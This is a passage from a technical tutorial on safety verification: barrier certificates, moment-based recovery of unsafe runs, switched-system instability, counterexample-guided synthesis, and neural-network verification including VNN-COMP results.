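- a violating state, at which one particular candidate breaks a certificate condition,
- a spurious counterexample, which exists in a relaxation but not in the system.

The system x′ = −x, with starting set [−1, 1] and unsafe set [1.5, 2], is safe, so it has no unsafe run, but it does have violating states and spurious counterexamples. The candidate B = x − 1.2 has the right sign on both sets, but at x = −1 its value increases at rate 1 as the system runs. This violating state proves only that x − 1.2 is not a certificate, and another function, x² − 1, is a certificate for the same system.

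The earlier dual solution for straight lines, which moves mass from 1 to 1.5 with its time spent at −0.5, is a spurious counterexample. It rules out only straight-line certificates, and a counterexample made of pseudo-moments rules out only sum-of-squares proofs of the chosen degree.

If we change the system to x′ = x, a trajectory that starts at 1 reaches 1.5 after about 0.41 units of time. This trajectory proves that the system is unsafe, so no certificate exists in any template. The engineer should stop searching and change the system.

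### Reading points off a moment matrix

Every real unsafe run gives a dual solution, which consists of a unit of mass at each end of the run and the run's occupation measure. The solver returns numbers that may be the moments of such measures, so to recover a run, we look for one that could have produced those numbers.

The moments of a measure are the integrals of the monomials, so in one variable mₖ is the integral of xᵏ. The moment matrix of degree d has the entry mᵢ₊ⱼ in row i and column j, where i and j go from 0 to d. For one unit of mass at a point a, mₖ = aᵏ, so the matrix of degree 1 has rows (1, a) and (a, a²). Its rank is 1, and a appears in its first row.

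With more than one point, we need a higher degree. Suppose the moments m₀ to m₄ are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The degree-2 matrix has rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Multiplying it by the vector (1, 0, −1) gives zero, so the average of (1 − x²)² is zero. All the mass must therefore be at −1 and 1, with half at each because m₁ = 0.

The matrix of degree 1 would not have been enough, because its rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1), also fit a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For that distribution m₄ = 3, and the matrix of degree 2 has rank 3 instead of 2. If the rank stays the same when the degree goes up, the lower-degree matrix has a flat extension, and the moments belong to a measure on exactly as many points as the rank.

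An occupation measure usually fails this test because its mass lies along a curve. But the starting and final measures of a single run are each concentrated at a point, and we only need the starting point because we can simulate the rest of the run from it.

### Recovering the worst run

Miller, Henrion and Sznaier (2020), in *Peak Estimation and Recovery with Occupation Measures*, apply this idea to the largest value that some function p takes along any trajectory up to a time T. Their algorithm has four steps:

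1. Solve the moment relaxation at degree d. Its value is an upper bound on the true maximum.
2. If the moment matrix of the starting measure has a flat extension, read off the starting states.
3. Simulate the system from each one and record the largest value of p on the way. This is a lower bound.
4. If the two bounds are close enough, stop. Otherwise raise d and repeat.

One of their examples is the system

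x₁′ = x₂t − 0.1x₁ − x₁x₂, x₂′ = x₁t − x₂ + x₁²,

which starts anywhere on the circle of radius 1 around (−0.75, 0) and runs for 5 units of time. The first three upper bounds on x₁ are 1.5473, 0.4981 and 0.4931. At the third degree, the second-largest eigenvalue of the moment matrix is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so its rank is 1 for practical purposes. The recovered starting state is (−1.674, −0.383), and the simulated run reaches (0.493, 0.029). The true maximum is therefore about 0.493.

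The example shows how the two bounds settle a safety question. If the unsafe set were x₁ ≥ 0.5, the first relaxation would be inconclusive, but the second would prove safety. If it were x₁ ≥ 0.49, no relaxation could prove safety, and the recovered run would be a real counterexample.

Miller and colleagues also test a system from Prajna and Jadbabaie's paper, x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂ + x₁³/3. It starts in a disc of radius 0.4 around (1.5, 0), and the unsafe set is half of a disc of radius 0.5 around (0, −0.5). They compute upper bounds on a safety margin that is negative exactly when no trajectory reaches the unsafe set. When the unsafe set is the lower left half of its disc, the bounds at degrees 3, 4 and 5 are 0.1178, −0.1326 and −0.1417, so degree 4 is enough to prove the system safe but degree 3 is not. When it is the upper left half, the trajectory recovered at degree 5 passes through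 the unsafe set.

### Why the engineer must simulate the recovered run

A flat extension shows that the moments come from points, but not that a trajectory connects those points. In the spurious counterexample for x′ = −x, all three measures are single points, so every moment matrix has rank 1. The method correctly returns 1 as the starting state and 1.5 as the final state, but a simulation from 1 decays towards zero and never reaches 1.5.

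A moment program of fixed degree can have a solution even when the system is safe, so a solution does not prove that the system is unsafe. For such programs, Miller and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they remark that a solution of the moment program is generally a more reliable way to certify that a system is unsafe than their recovery algorithm, which needs matrices of nearly minimal rank.

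The engineer should also check that the simulated run begins in the starting set, stays in X until it becomes unsafe, and enters the unsafe set by more than the simulation's numerical error. In the first example, rounding puts the printed starting state slightly outside the circle (its squared distance from the centre is 1.0005), so the engineer should move it back onto the circle before simulating. If the recovered final state looks more reliable than the starting state, the engineer can instead run the system backwards from the final state and check whether the run ends in the starting set.

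Recovery can fail even when the system is unsafe, because the algorithm assumes that finitely many runs attain the maximum and becomes sensitive to numerical errors as the degree rises. If it returns nothing, the result remains inconclusive.

### Reconstructing the whole path on a grid

Some problems need the path as well as its endpoints, for example when the system has a control input that may change at every moment. *Reconstructing trajectories from the moments of occupation measures* (Claeys, 2014) recovers the path from the occupation measure. The method places a grid over time, states and controls, and gives each grid point an unknown nonnegative weight. A linear program then chooses the weights that minimize the largest difference between the moments of the weighted grid points and the solver's moments. This program always has a solution, and the points with positive weight trace the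 path.

A full grid is usually too large. With 100 points each for time, three states and one control, it needs 100⁵ weights, or 10 billion. Claeys therefore reconstructs one coordinate at a time, using only the moments that involve time and that coordinate. Each linear program then has 10,000 weights at the same resolution, but the reconstructed coordinates together may not obey the dynamics. He uses the result as the initial guess for a local optimizer, which enforces the dynamics.

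In one example, a point has to move from 0 to 0.75 in one unit of time, keep the integral of x² small, and avoid a round obstacle in the plane of time and position. Passing below the obstacle seems to give a smaller integral, but a point that does so can't reach 0.75 in time. The lower route misleads local optimizers that start from a poor guess. The second relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.141 on the integral and the sixth gives 0.164, while the true optimum is 0.176. The local optimizer found the optimum even when it started from the second relaxation's rough path, so a loose relaxation can still lead to the right run.

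Claeys also reconstructs measures that do not change with time. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the grid points with positive weight lie on the periodic orbit and at the equilibrium. An engineer could use such a reconstruction to diagnose a failed barrier search, because equilibria and periodic orbits can produce dual solutions unrelated to the unsafe set.

### Switched systems, where failure comes with a guarantee

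Switched linear systems can also move in discrete steps, with any one of the matrices A₁, …, Aₘ multiplying the state at each step. The joint spectral radius ρ is the largest growth factor per step that any sequence of these matrices can sustain. The state always shrinks to zero if ρ is below 1, but if ρ is above 1, some sequence makes the state grow without limit and is therefore a counterexample to stability.

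*Certifying Unstability of Switched Systems Using Sum of Squares Programming* (Legat, Parrilo and Jungers, 2017) shows how to turn the dual solution for these systems into a switching sequence whose growth rate has a guaranteed lower bound. The certificate is a form p of degree 2d that is positive away from the origin and makes γ²ᵈp(x) − p(Aᵢx) a sum of squares for every i, which proves that ρ ≤ γ. Let γ* be the smallest bound that the search can prove at this degree.

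For γ below γ*, the search is infeasible and the dual has a solution. It assigns a list of pseudo-moments to each matrix. Let Eᵢ[q] be the value that the list for Aᵢ gives to a form q of degree 2d. The dual constraint is that every sum of squares q satisfies

E₁[q(A₁x)] + … + Eₘ[q(Aₘx)] ≥ γ²ᵈ (E₁[q] + … + Eₘ[q]).

If the pseudo-moments came from real measures, this would mean that applying the matrices multiplies the total value of q by at least γ²ᵈ.

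Their simplest example has two matrices, A₁ = e₁e₂ᵀ and A₂ = e₂e₁ᵀ, where e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). A₁ sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, 0), and A₂ sends it to (0, x₁). Neither matrix increases the length of x, so ρ ≤ 1. The dual solution at γ = 1 puts half a unit of mass at (0, 1) for A₁ and half a unit at (1, 0) for A₂. A₁ moves (0, 1) to (1, 0), and A₂ moves it back. The dual solution therefore describes a real cycle in which the state never shrinks, so ρ = 1. Neither matrix can produce a cycle like this alone, because applying either one twice gives zero. If we multiplied both matrices by 1.1, the same cycle would make the state grow by 10% at every step.

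Usually the dual solution is not a cycle, and a rounding procedure has to build the sequence:

1. Solve the dual for some γ slightly below γ*.
2. Choose a strictly positive form q₀, such as ‖x‖²ᵈ.
3. Compute Eᵢ[q₀(Aᵢx)] for each i, choose the matrix that gives the largest value, and call its index σ₁.
4. Let q₁(x) = q₀(A_σ₁x), and repeat step 3 with q₁ in place of q₀.

After k rounds, qₖ(x) is q₀ applied to A_σ₁A_σ₂…A_σₖx, so the matrix chosen last acts first. For the two-matrix system with q₀ = x₁² + x₂², both matrices give 1/2 in the first round. Choosing A₁ gives q₁ = x₂². In the second round, A₁ gives zero and A₂ gives 1/2, so the procedure chooses A₂ and q₂ = x₁². It must then choose A₁ again, and it continues to alternate, which recovers the cycle.

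The guarantee follows from the dual constraint. The m values in step 3 add up to at least γ²ᵈ times the value chosen in the previous round, so the largest is at least γ²ᵈ/m times that value. The values can sustain this rate only if the product of the chosen matrices has, in the limit, a growth rate per step of at least γ/m^(1/(2d)).

With this bound, a failed search gives a lower limit on ρ. Suppose a system has two matrices, and the search cannot prove ρ ≤ 1 at degree 2. Then γ* ≥ 1, so ρ is at least 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the search still fails at degree 12, ρ is at least 2^(−1/12), or about 0.94. The system may still be stable, but then its slowest-decaying run shrinks by at most about 6% per step. If γ* exceeds m^(1/(2d)), the system is unstable.

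A longer example by Legat and colleagues uses four 2-by-2 matrices, which apply both, one or neither of two feedback gains, and a graph that restricts the order in which the matrices may act. The exact growth rate is 0.97482. The procedure found a sequence with this rate at degree 8 when it chose one matrix at a time, but needed only degree 2 when it compared sequences of three. Reading points directly off the moment matrices gave only 0.939255.

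The degree 2 solution shows how reading off points can go wrong. Its pseudo-moments corresponded to single points, but mass arrived at one node of the graph in the directions (1, −0.027) and (0.423, −0.906) and left it in the directions (0.875, 0.485) and (0.757, −0.653), which no real run does. Low-degree solutions can also miss important transitions. Up to degree 8, the dual gave no weight to two transitions that became important at degrees 10 and 12, so a zero weight is not a good reason to delete a transition from the model.

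The guarantee covers an infinite sequence, which nobody can check step by step. In practice the sequence soon becomes periodic, so the engineer can multiply the matrices of one period and compute the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the product. If that value exceeds 1, the system is unstable, regardless of solver errors. Legat and colleagues caution that they can't guarantee the accuracy of such finite bounds unless the dual measures consist of finitely many points.

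### Using violating states to improve the search

A violating state rules out the current candidate and usually many others, but it does not prove the system unsafe. Counterexample-guided synthesis uses these states to narrow the search for a certificate. A learner proposes a function that meets the certificate conditions at a finite list of states. A verifier then searches the whole state space for a violating state. If none exists, the function is a certificate. Otherwise, the learner adds the violating state to the list and proposes a new function.

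Because the list is finite, the learner only has to solve a linear program. If that program is infeasible, no function in the template meets the conditions even at the listed states, so the template contains no certificate. This conclusion does not depend on sums of squares, so it is stronger than what we can conclude from an infeasible sum-of-squares program.

However, the loop may never end, even when the template contains a certificate. Take x′ = −x again, and suppose the learner proposes

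B = (x − 1)(x + 1 + c)

with the largest c ≤ 1 that the listed states allow. B always has the right sign on the starting and unsafe sets, but it rises when x is between −c/2 and 0. For c = 1 it rises fastest at −1/4. Once the verifier adds this state, the learner must choose c ≤ 1/2. The next violating state is −1/8, which requires c ≤ 1/4, and so on. The candidates approach the valid certificate x² − 1 but never reach it.

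To guarantee that it terminates, the algorithm has to ignore certificates whose margin is too small. *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples* (Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) does this for systems that follow different linear equations in different regions. It looks for a Lyapunov function that is the maximum of m linear functions, called pieces. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard even for m = 2. If a piece fails at a state, either one of the other m − 1 pieces must be larger there or the failing piece must change, which gives m possibilities. The algorithm explores these as branches of a tree and solves a linear program on each.

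If every branch of the basic algorithm becomes infeasible, no Lyapunov function with m pieces exists, but the algorithm may run forever. A modified version always picks a candidate near the middle of the remaining set, so each violating state removes at least a fixed fraction of the set's volume. It abandons a branch when the remaining set no longer contains a ball of radius ε. This version always terminates, but its failure rules out only m-piece functions that would remain valid if their coefficients changed by up to ε.

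A companion paper, *Counterexample-guided computation of polyhedral Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems* (Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2022), removes the limit on the number of pieces. The learner imposes slightly stricter conditions than the verifier checks, so a candidate that meets them at one state also meets the verifier's conditions at all nearby states. Each new violating state must therefore be at least some fixed distance from the earlier ones in the same region. Scaling a state doesn't affect whether it violates the conditions, so all the states can be chosen from a unit sphere, which has room for only finitely many states spaced this way.

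The user sets the strict conditions by choosing how elongated the function's level curves may be and how much margin the function must have. The paper's example is a planar system that circles the origin. The state shrinks by about 47% on each pass through the upper half-plane and grows by about 3% on each pass through the lower half. The system is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. With a required margin of 0.05, the algorithm found a polyhedral Lyapunov function after 27 steps. With a margin of 0.1, it reported failure after 20 steps. That report was correct because no function meets the stricter limits, even though the system is stable.

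The same thing happened on a standard benchmark with an uncertain parameter between 0 and α. For α = 6, the algorithm found a function with 300 pieces in about five minutes. For α = 6.87, it proved that no function meets the same limits, although other researchers had already found a polyhedral Lyapunov function with 9,694 vertices. To interpret a failure, an engineer therefore has to know which limits the algorithm used.

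### Neural networks and language models as learners

Many recent methods use a neural network as the certificate and train it on the violating states. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes this as pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier, and reports that it works on many kinds of problem.

Training is not a convex problem, however, so if the network still violates a condition after training, better weights may exist that training did not find. Berger and Sankaranarayanan point out that these methods may miss a Lyapunov function even if one exists.

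*PolarNet* (2026) describes the usual stopping rule, which accepts the network once the verifier can find no violating state. This is a proof only if the verifier has ruled out violations at every state. Verifiers that sample states or use local optimization can miss violations.

Exact verifiers are often SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. The engineer asks for a state that violates a condition, and the answer "no solution" proves the condition. For formulas with functions such as sines and exponentials, the solver dReal may answer "δ-sat", which means that a slightly loosened version of the formula has a solution. A real violating state may or may not exist.

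*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, October 2026) used a language model as the learner. The model proposes a formula, and SMT solvers and the proof checker Lean test each condition. Violating states and failed proofs go back to the model. The method produced verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems (77%), compared with 60% when the model had a single attempt without feedback. For 22 of the 81 certificates, SMT solvers alone could not settle every condition, even though all the conditions were true. Cao and colleagues record a candidate as rejected only if they find a violation, and as unresolved if a proof is missing. They report "search exhaustion" when the budget runs out without a certificate, and none of these three outcomes shows that the system is unsafe.

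Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, give a test that can prove or refute a certificate. A ReLU network is a continuous function made of linear pieces, so its gradient jumps where two pieces meet. They prove that trajectories cannot leave the certified region exactly when the system never points outwards on any linear piece of the region's boundary. Their algorithm finds one boundary piece by repeatedly halving a line segment between a safe and an unsafe state, then follows the boundary from piece to piece and tests each one.

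The method verified 17 of 24 networks and refuted the other 7, taking between 4 seconds and almost 9 hours for each. The networks were for four systems with two to six state variables. An earlier method verified 5 of the networks, returned "unknown" for 13 and crashed on 6. Of the 13 unknowns, 9 were valid certificates. Each system had at least one verified network, so all four are safe, and the 7 refutations show only that those networks were bad certificates.

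### Searching for an unsafe run directly

An engineer can also search for an unsafe run without using certificates, which is called falsification. The simplest method simulates the system from many starting states. A better one measures how close each run comes to the unsafe set and uses an optimizer to choose starting states whose runs come closer. A single unsafe run shows that the system is unsafe, and this approach works even when the engineer has a simulator but no equations.

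If the search finds nothing, the system may still be unsafe. Miller and Sznaier (2021), in *Bounding the Distance to Unsafe Sets with Convex Optimization*, explain this using the smallest distance between any trajectory and the unsafe set. Every simulated run gives an upper bound on this distance, but proving safety requires a positive lower bound that holds for all trajectories. Their relaxations give lower bounds. In one example, where the unsafe set is again a half-disc, the lower bound is 0.2831, and a run starting near (1.489, −0.400) comes that close. Simulation alone could not have shown that no other run comes closer.

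A search can easily miss an unsafe run. If we extend the starting set of the earlier equation x′ = x² − x³ from [−1, 0] to [−1, 0.001] and keep the unsafe set [0.5, 1], every trajectory that starts above 0 becomes unsafe. These starting states make up only about 0.1% of the set, so a search that tries a thousand random starting states has a 37% chance of missing them all. The fastest of these trajectories, which starts at 0.001, takes about 1,005 units of time to reach 0.5. After 100 units it has only reached about 0.0011, so a search that stops there would find no unsafe run, however many starting states it tried.

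A local optimizer can still get stuck at a local minimum, because the distance to the unsafe set is generally not a convex function of the starting state. Starting it from a recovered dual solution, as Claeys does for control problems, gives it a better chance of finding the worst run overall.

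## The relaxation gap in neural network verification

Engineers who verify a neural network usually check whether its output stays within given limits for every input in a box, which is a simpler question than whether a system ever becomes unsafe. For an image classifier, the box might contain every image whose pixels each differ from a given picture by at most ε, and the limits might require the correct class to keep the highest score. A counterexample is an input in the box whose output breaks the limits, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

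Many verifiers replace the network with a relaxation that is easier to analyse. As in a sum-of-squares search, a good enough bound on the relaxation proves the property, but a bad bound may come from behaviour that the relaxation allows but the network never produces.

### Why the exact question is hard

Most networks in this field consist of ReLU units. A unit computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z has the same sign for every input in the box, the unit is linear there, because it either always outputs z or always outputs zero. Only the unstable units, whose z can have either sign, cause difficulty. Fixing the sign of z for all k unstable units leaves a linear problem, but there can be 2ᵏ combinations of signs.

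The exact question is NP-hard. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that hides logic puzzles inside networks. A puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to make all of them true. In a simplified version of the encoding, each variable is an input between 0 and 1, and the output is a sum of two kinds of terms:

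- xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) for each variable, which is zero if xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between,
- ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) for the clause above, which, when every input is 0 or 1, is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.

The output reaches zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that can decide whether the output is always positive can solve the puzzle. Verification is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle in the worst case, but four of the tools in the competition settled all 100 puzzles in the benchmark, which have up to 100 variables.

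### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a unit's z lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u. The triangle relaxation replaces y = ReLU(z) with three inequalities:

- y ≥ 0,
- y ≥ z,
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For an unstable ReLU unit, whose input x ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the verifier replaces the exact output y = max(0, x) with three linear constraints: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). These describe a triangle, the smallest convex region containing the unit's graph. Once every unstable unit is replaced this way, finding the largest output the constraints allow is a linear program. The method is sound because the constraints allow every output the network can produce.

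To see what else it allows, take a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and two identical units, y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(x). The output weights are +1 and −1, so the output y₁ − y₂ is always 0. In the relaxation, both y₁ and y₂ can be anything between max(0, x) and (x + 1)/2. At x = 0, the program can therefore choose y₁ = 0.5 and y₂ = 0, which gives an output of 0.5. No other choice does better, since

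y₁ − y₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x) = (1 − |x|)/2.

The verifier can't prove that the output stays below 0.4. The program's solution is a spurious counterexample, because both units actually output 0 when x = 0. The two triangles don't encode the fact that the units' outputs are always equal.

Splitting the box at x = 0 removes the gap. On [−1, 0] both units output 0, and on [0, 1] both output x. Neither unit is unstable on either half, so the bound on each half is exactly 0.

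### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had many algorithms for computing bounds of this kind. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proved that all methods that relax each layer separately, including those that work with the dual problem, face the same limit on how tight their bounds can be. For ReLU networks, that limit is the bound from the linear program that relaxes each ReLU to a triangle, using the tightest l and u that the relaxation can supply.

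Computing this bound requires solving two linear programs for almost every unit. The experiments used a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. One experiment measured robust error on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some change of at most ε to each pixel.

An attack that follows the network's gradient gave a lower bound on this error. An exact solver, with up to an hour to work, gave both a lower and an upper bound. These are some of the results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each:

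| Training method | ε | True robust error | Best layer-wise bound | Fast layer-wise bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To minimize the relaxed bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the third row, the exact solver proved at least 65.63% of the images safe from any such change, while the best layer-wise bound proved only 38.41% safe. For at least 27% of the test images, the property is true but no layer-wise bound can prove it. This gap is only about 3% for the last network, whose training had already made the relaxation tight.

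A second experiment estimated the largest ε at which an image is still safe. On ten MNIST images, for networks trained normally or on attacked images, the attack succeeded at an ε typically 1.5 to 5 times the largest ε that could be proved safe. Some of this difference may come from the attack, which doesn't always find the smallest harmful change.

### Tighter relaxations

Salman and colleagues trace part of the looseness to relaxing each unit in a layer separately, which can lose the correlations between units. Their limit does not cover two existing methods they name, a stronger linear relaxation by Anderson and colleagues and a semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues. A second small network helps explain how such methods can give tighter bounds. It has inputs a and b in [−1, 1], units y₁ = ReLU(a + b) and y₂ = ReLU(a − b), and output y₁ + y₂. The output equals a + max(|a|,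 |b|), so its true maximum is 2. The triangle relaxations give y₁ + y₂ ≤ a + 2, so their bound is 3.

One improvement is to bound each unit in terms of all its inputs instead of only their sum. Since a ≤ 1, y₁ is at most 1 + b and y₂ is at most 1 − b. Adding these gives the exact bound of 2. However, a unit with many inputs can need exponentially many such inequalities. This improvement also does not help with the two identical units, because each has a single input and its triangle is already the tightest possible convex region.

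A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that each involve several units. For the identical units, y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0 is such an inequality, and it closes the gap. Finding good joint inequalities takes much more computation as the groups of units grow, so in practice the groups have to be small.

A semidefinite relaxation starts from the fact that y = ReLU(z) exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y² = yz. It then replaces products such as y² and yz with pseudo-moments, as in a sum-of-squares search. Writing E for the pseudo-average, the equation E[y²] = E[yz] implies

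E[y] ≤ (E[z] + √E[z²])/2.

In the second network, the squares of a + b and a − b add up to 2a² + 2b², which is at most 4. Their square roots therefore add up to at most 2√2, so the output is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This argument doesn't work for the triangle relaxation because its linear program has no variables for squares.

This relaxation still gives 0.5 for the identical units. We can improve it by adding the products of inequalities from different units, y₁(y₂ − x) ≥ 0 and y₂(y₁ − x) ≥ 0. Then E[y₁y₂] is at least both E[y₁²] and E[y₂²], so E[(y₁ − y₂)²] is at most zero and the two averages must be equal.

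| Relaxation | Bound on y₁ − y₂ (identical units) | Bound on y₁ + y₂ (second network) |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 0.5 | 3 |
| Semidefinite, without products between units | 0.5 | 2.41 |
| Each unit over all its inputs | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both units jointly | 0 | 2 |
| True maximum | 0 | 2 |

Joint relaxations also have a limit, which appears if we move one of the identical units to a second layer. Let the first layer compute y₁ = ReLU(x) and p = ReLU(x + 1), which equals x + 1 on this box. The second layer passes on y₁ and computes y₂ = ReLU(p − 1) = ReLU(x), so the output y₁ − y₂ is still always 0.

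The first layer produces y₁ = 0, p = 0 at x = −1 and y₁ = 1, p = 2 at x = 1. Any convex region that contains both points also contains their midpoint, y₁ = 0.5, p = 1. From there the second layer computes y₂ = 0, so the output is 0.5 again. A method that passes only a convex region from one layer to the next can't exclude this value, however tightly it relaxes each layer. Relaxing all layers jointly with the smallest convex region would give the exact answer, but computing that bound is as hard as the original problem.

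### Branch and bound

Branch and bound avoids this limit by repeating the split at x = 0 wherever the relaxation is too loose:

1. Bound the output on the current part of the box. If the bound is within the limits, discard that part.
2. Otherwise, look for an input in that part that breaks the limit. If there is one, the property is false.
3. If the search finds none, divide the part in two and repeat on both.

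The verifier has proved the property once no parts remain. It can divide a part by splitting an input's range or by fixing the sign of an unstable unit. Splitting ranges works well when the network has few inputs, while fixing signs suits image networks, which have thousands.

When the verifier has fixed the signs of all the unstable units in a part, the network is linear there and the linear program is exact. If the program's solution breaks the limit, it is a real input on which the network breaks the limit. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks. The developers of the verifier PyRAT state in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that it always reaches an answer given enough time. But a network with 200 unstable units can have up to 2²⁰⁰ parts, or about 10⁶⁰. Branch and bound therefore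 fails when the verifier runs out of time, whereas a relaxation used alone fails because its bound is too loose.

The bounds must be quick to compute because the verifier may need them for a huge number of parts. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, usually avoids solving a linear program for each part by placing one line above each unstable unit and one below, then combining these lines through the layers on a graphics processor (GPU). For the two identical units, it could use (x + 1)/2 above y₁ and αx below y₂, for any α between 0 and 1. The output is then at most (x + 1)/2 − αx, whose largest value on the box is 1/2 + |1/2 − α|. This bound is 1 at α = 0 and falls to 0.5, the best that the triangles allow, at α = 1/2. The tool uses the gradient of the bound to adjust α. The β in its name refers to a technique for including the conditions from earlier splits, such as z ≥ 0, in the same calculation.

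Results from 2026 suggest how much the splitting contributes. The organizers' baseline tool, SuperSimple, runs an attack, then computes bounds with an adjustable α, and returns no answer if neither settles the question. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while five tools that also split the problem proved all 139.

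### Results from the 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for these verifiers. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organizers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing. Answering therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the answer has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

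In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the regular track, which contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. It proved 1,493 properties and found 1,082 counterexamples, leaving 124 instances (4.6%) open. All but one of these came from three image benchmarks, with 71 from CIFAR-100, 27 from CORA and 25 from TinyImageNet.

In 2026, the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 and had 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN again came first, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It failed to settle the other 209 instances (6.2%), including one it answered incorrectly. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second and settled 3,108 instances without a wrong answer.

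The unsettled share rose from 4.6% to 6.2% because eight benchmarks were added to the regular track, and the share on those was 17%. On the 16 benchmarks already in the track, some of them in new versions, it fell to 3.5%, so the overall rise does not mean that verifiers got worse. The overall share depends heavily on which benchmarks the participants choose.

The largest group of unsettled instances, 77 of the 209, came from a benchmark of small vision transformers with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 properties in this benchmark hold. No tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's creators had already removed the images on which an attack succeeded. ACT's 200 answers are weaker evidence than checked proofs would be, because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and the competition doesn't yet require proofs that others can check.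 The organizers name such proofs as a long-term goal.

Longer time limits do not remove the problem. The creator of another 2026 benchmark ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, all trained to be easier to verify. It timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5%. For the two CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 2/255, the results were

| Network | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible range of robust accuracy |
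|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

The verifier completed more proofs for the standard network, but the wide network could be more robust, depending on what the timed-out runs would have shown with more time.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

In 2025 the organizers found that some counterexamples, which should be easy to check, broke the network property on one machine but not on another. Computers round after every arithmetic operation, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and different hardware may use different orders. If the output is almost exactly at the property's limit, this difference can determine whether it breaks the limit.

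The organizers therefore published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no numerical tolerance when they reran it, and the other allowed an error of up to 10⁻⁶. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the only change in the rankings was a swap between fifth and sixth place.

The tolerance had a much larger effect on the number of wrong answers. Across all tools in the regular track, the count rose from 62 under the exact rule to 495 with the tolerance, because more counterexamples were accepted against tools that had declared the property true. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and whose claims that a property holds are not sound. But on CIFAR-100, the verifier NNV had declared 190 of 200 properties true and ranked first under the exact rule. With the tolerance, 19 of these answers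 counted as wrong and it ranked last. The exact rule also gave credit for 30 false claims on a benchmark in which every property has a planted counterexample.

Allowing a tolerance changes the property being checked. A property can be true as stated but false once the limits are slightly looser, so a correct proof and an accepted counterexample can contradict each other. For 2026 the organizers adopted a compromise. The input must lie exactly within the box, and a fixed version of the software computes the output. If the output breaks the limit with no tolerance, the counterexample is valid and overrides any claim that the property holds. If the output comes within 10⁻⁴ of breaking the limit, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against other tools.

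Ladner and colleagues point out that the reference software also rounds, so the rule makes borderline results reproducible but doesn't show what exact arithmetic would give. An engineer should prefer a counterexample that breaks the limit by more than the rounding error, for the same reason that a simulated unsafe run should go well into the unsafe set.

### Networks that control a system

When a network acts as a controller, its output changes the state, which becomes its next input. Verifiers for such systems usually compute a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time. If none of the sets up to a deadline contains an unsafe state, the system is safe until then. The verifier has to enclose the true set in a shape it can store, so it may add states the system never reaches, and these become starting states for the next step.

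*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools attempted 12 problems of this kind. In one problem, TORA, a cart on a spring carries a rotating arm, and a network sets the force on the arm once per second. Each of the four state variables starts in an interval of width 0.1 and must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds.

If we ignore the arm's weak effect on the cart, the cart's position and velocity follow x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁, so the set of possible states rotates by one radian per second without changing shape. Suppose a tool replaces this set every second with the smallest upright box around it. Each replacement multiplies the box's width by cos 1 + sin 1, or about 1.38. After 12 seconds the box is wider than the allowed range, although the true set is never wider than about 0.14.

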